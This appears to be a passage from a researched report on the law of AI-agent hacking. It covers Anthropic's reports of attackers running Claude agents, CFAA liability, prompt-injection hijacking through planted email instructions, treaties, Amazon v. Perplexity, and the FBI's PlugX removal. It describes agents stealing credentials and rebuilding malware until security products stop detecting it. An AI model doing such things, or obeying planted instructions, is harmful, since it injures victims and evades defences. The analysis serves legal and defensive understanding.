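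One group, which Anthropic assessed was spying for Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Microsoft had described part of the group's activity in July 2026, so this case depends less on Anthropic's account than the 2025 case does.

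The other main cases involved criminals who steal data and threaten to publish it unless they are paid. One of them collected login credentials for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, attackers stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on that account would have identified a legitimate business.

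Anthropic found no hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, but it can only see what people do with Claude. A group that switches to an open-weight model on its own hardware has no provider watching it.

### Criminal charges and sanctions

These intrusions are crimes in most countries, whether a person or an agent carries them out. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids anyone to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The act also punishes anyone who intentionally damages a computer by knowingly sending a program or command. It covers computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications.

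Someone who hijacks another person's agent by planting an instruction in an email could probably be guilty too. The owner allowed the agent to read the email but didn't allow a stranger to control the agent.

Hackers abroad are difficult to arrest. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, and none of them has stood trial. In March 2025 it charged 12 more Chinese nationals, two of them police officers. Such charges do make travel risky for the accused. In July 2025, Italian police at a Milan airport arrested Xu Zewei, whom the United States accuses of hacking for Chinese state security.

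Governments can impose sanctions on a hacker without arresting them. The US Treasury can freeze the hacker's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with them, and the EU has a similar scheme. Sanctions can hurt a contractor that wants foreign customers, but they matter much less to an intelligence officer whose salary and bank account are at home.

Charges and sanctions require investigators to identify who was responsible, and AI may make that harder. Anthropic thinks an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because one person with agents can do what used to take a skilled team.

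### Treaties and the duties of states

The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to make hacking a crime, preserve electronic evidence and help each other investigate. The United States and most European countries belong to it. China and Russia don't, but both signed a newer United Nations convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States didn't sign then, and human rights groups warned that governments could use the treaty to obtain data on their critics.

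Neither treaty would bring the operators of the 2025 campaign to an American court. A state can refuse to extradite its own citizens, as Chinese law requires, though it may then have to consider prosecuting them itself. If the state ordered the attack, it is unlikely to prosecute them or hand over evidence.

A state may also have a duty to stop private hackers who work from its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. France and the Netherlands think this duty applies to cyberattacks. Britain thinks there is too little state practice to establish a specific rule. A UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, endorsed the idea in 2015, but only as a voluntary norm.

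Even a binding duty would have limits. Its supporters generally expect a state to take reasonable steps once it knows of an attack, but don't expect it to monitor all traffic for attacks. International law also doesn't clearly prohibit spying in peacetime, so a state could argue that stealing files violated nobody's rights.

The duty could also be inconvenient for the United States. In 2025 the attackers used a model made by Anthropic, an American company, to reach organisations in several countries. If Anthropic had not closed the accounts itself, the victims' governments could, on a broad reading of the duty, have demanded that the US government stop the attacks once it knew about them.

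### When the user agrees and the website objects

An agent that nobody invited clearly lacks permission, but it is harder to tell whether an agent has permission when a user sends it to a website whose owner doesn't want it there. The leading case on this, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, is between two American companies, but a foreign agent would raise the same question.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the appeals court's description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits. This setup is much like an agent with a local harness and a hosted model.

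Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. On 31 October 2025 Amazon formally demanded that Perplexity stop, and in November it sued under the CFAA and a similar Californian law.

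In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's AI assistant out of the online store. The judge relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that had entered Facebook accounts with passwords users had given it. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* quotes the principle that users' consent is "not sufficient" once the website has expressly withdrawn permission. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction within days, before it took effect.

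On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first federal appeals court ruling on how the CFAA applies to such agents. The judges reasoned that the CFAA punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They concluded that the customer was the person using Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity. The Californian claim failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make customers criminals for using an agent. EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in court, called the conclusion right "as both a legal and technical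 matter".

The court limited its ruling to the CFAA and the facts before it. It didn't decide that a user's consent always prevails, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. It added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman noted that this might expose users to claims from Amazon. Goldman also expected courts to look more closely at what an agent's provider does, and to hold the provider responsible if it exceeds a limit that nobody has yet defined.

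Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then switched to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If true, this could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on what each company's computers did.

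Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Meta refused, and Amazon blocked Muse without waiting for a court. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta said that Muse couldn't see users' passwords.

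The ruling probably protects a foreign company best when its agent acts from the user's own computer. An American who connects a local copy of OpenClaw to Moonshot's model is in a similar position to a Comet user. Kimi Claw is hosted in the cloud, so Moonshot's servers might connect to the website directly, and a court could more easily find that Moonshot had accessed it. The website's owner could also sue for breach of contract, but a judgment against a company in Beijing would be hard to collect. Blocking the agent would usually be quicker than suing, if the website can recognise it.

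An employer's refusal to allow an agent has a different legal effect from a website's. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that people don't break the CFAA by misusing information they are entitled to access. An accountant who lets a banned agent read the firm's invoices might lose their job, but under that ruling probably hasn't committed computer fraud.

### How the FBI deleted PlugX

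Criminal law can punish an intruder, but the intruder's software may stay on the computer. American authorities have sometimes removed such software themselves, without asking the computers' owners. One of the best-documented cases involves PlugX, a program that lets hackers run commands and steal files remotely. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had deleted a version of PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, many of them in private homes. The department said the Chinese government had paid a hacking group known as Mustang Panda to develop this version.

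French police led the operation with Sekoia.io, a French security company. PlugX was not an AI agent, but it took its orders in a similar way. Each infected computer contacted a control server at an address fixed in the malware. By its own account, Sekoia.io had acquired that address in 2023 for $7, and the French authorities later gained access to the server. They could then give orders to the malware. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, a sworn statement by an FBI agent, explains how the deletion worked:

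1. An infected computer contacted the server.
2. The server asked for the computer's internet address, which showed whether it was in the United States.
3. If it was, the server sent a command, already built into PlugX, to delete itself.
4. PlugX removed its files and the settings that started it, and then shut down.

The server could have sent the same command anywhere in the world. The FBI limited its part to American computers because an American warrant does not authorise police action in another country.

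A US judge can normally issue search warrants only for property in the judge's own district, which is a problem when infected computers are spread across the country. A 2016 amendment to the rules of criminal procedure, Rule 41(b)(6)(B), lets one judge authorise investigators to search computers remotely anywhere in the country and seize or copy what is stored on them. The case must involve the offence of damaging computers, and the damaged computers must be in at least five districts. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* explains that the drafters were responding to botnets, which are networks of infected computers under criminals' control.

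A judge in Pennsylvania issued the first PlugX warrant on 28 August 2024. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI obtained nine in a row. The warrants allowed the FBI to delete PlugX but not to read or copy the owners' files. The FBI had tested the deletion command beforehand and found that it did not affect legitimate files.

The FBI did not tell the owners beforehand, so they had no chance to object, though most would presumably have wanted a Chinese spying tool removed from their devices. The FBI asked the court to keep the warrants secret until January because hackers who heard about the operation could change the malware. The rule requires only "reasonable efforts" to notify people. The FBI asked internet providers to inform affected customers and posted an announcement on its website, but some owners may never have seen either notice.

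The operation left many computers infected. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. The FBI may have reached more than a tenth of the infected machines, because one computer can use several addresses over time. In December 2024, after almost four months, it still believed that numerous computers had PlugX. An earlier operation against Emotet, a criminal botnet, had a similar result. According to an affidavit from February 2021, about 2,000 American computers had received a file from the police in under four weeks, but thousands of others known to have been infected had not.

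### Agents that adapt or return

PlugX was unusually easy to remove. Its control address stayed the same, a cooperative police force had access to the server, and the malware contained its own delete command. Investigators would probably not have all of these advantages against a hacker who used an agent.

The agent might not be on the victim's computer. If the harness runs on the attacker's server, the attacker may have only a stolen password or an extra user account on the victim's machine. Deleting a program wouldn't keep the attacker out. The owner would have to change the passwords and repair whatever flaw let the agent in. The PlugX warrants didn't allow the FBI to do this. After removing PlugX, the Justice Department still advised people to install security updates to prevent reinfection.

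An agent that does install software could replace it faster than a court can act. The Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 report had agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. The FBI tested one delete command and used it for four months. If the malware changed every day, the FBI would need a new method each time and would have to test it on the many kinds of computers people own. A mistake could damage thousands of them. Investigators could use AI to write removal tools more quickly, but a judge might hesitate to approve a tool that nobody had fully checked.

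Cutting off what the agents depend on may be more practical. If they use a hosted model, the provider can stop all of them at once by closing the account, although the attacker may soon open another. If they run an open-weight model on rented machines, police can seize the servers in their own country and ask other governments for help with servers abroad. France helped the FBI with the PlugX server, but the FBI couldn't expect the same from China or Russia.

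The 2025 campaign had about 30 targets worldwide, and a large organisation that learns of a break-in can also agree to a search or hire specialists. Remote deletion under a warrant is more useful when thousands of people don't know that their home computers are infected.

The warrant rule would not let the FBI remove an agent that the computer's owner had chosen to install. It requires the computer to have been "damaged without authorization", and a person who signs up for Kimi Claw or downloads OpenClaw has authorised it. To delete such agents from private computers, the government would need a new law and would have to defend searching the computers of people who had done nothing to anyone else's. Many owners could also reinstall the program the same day.
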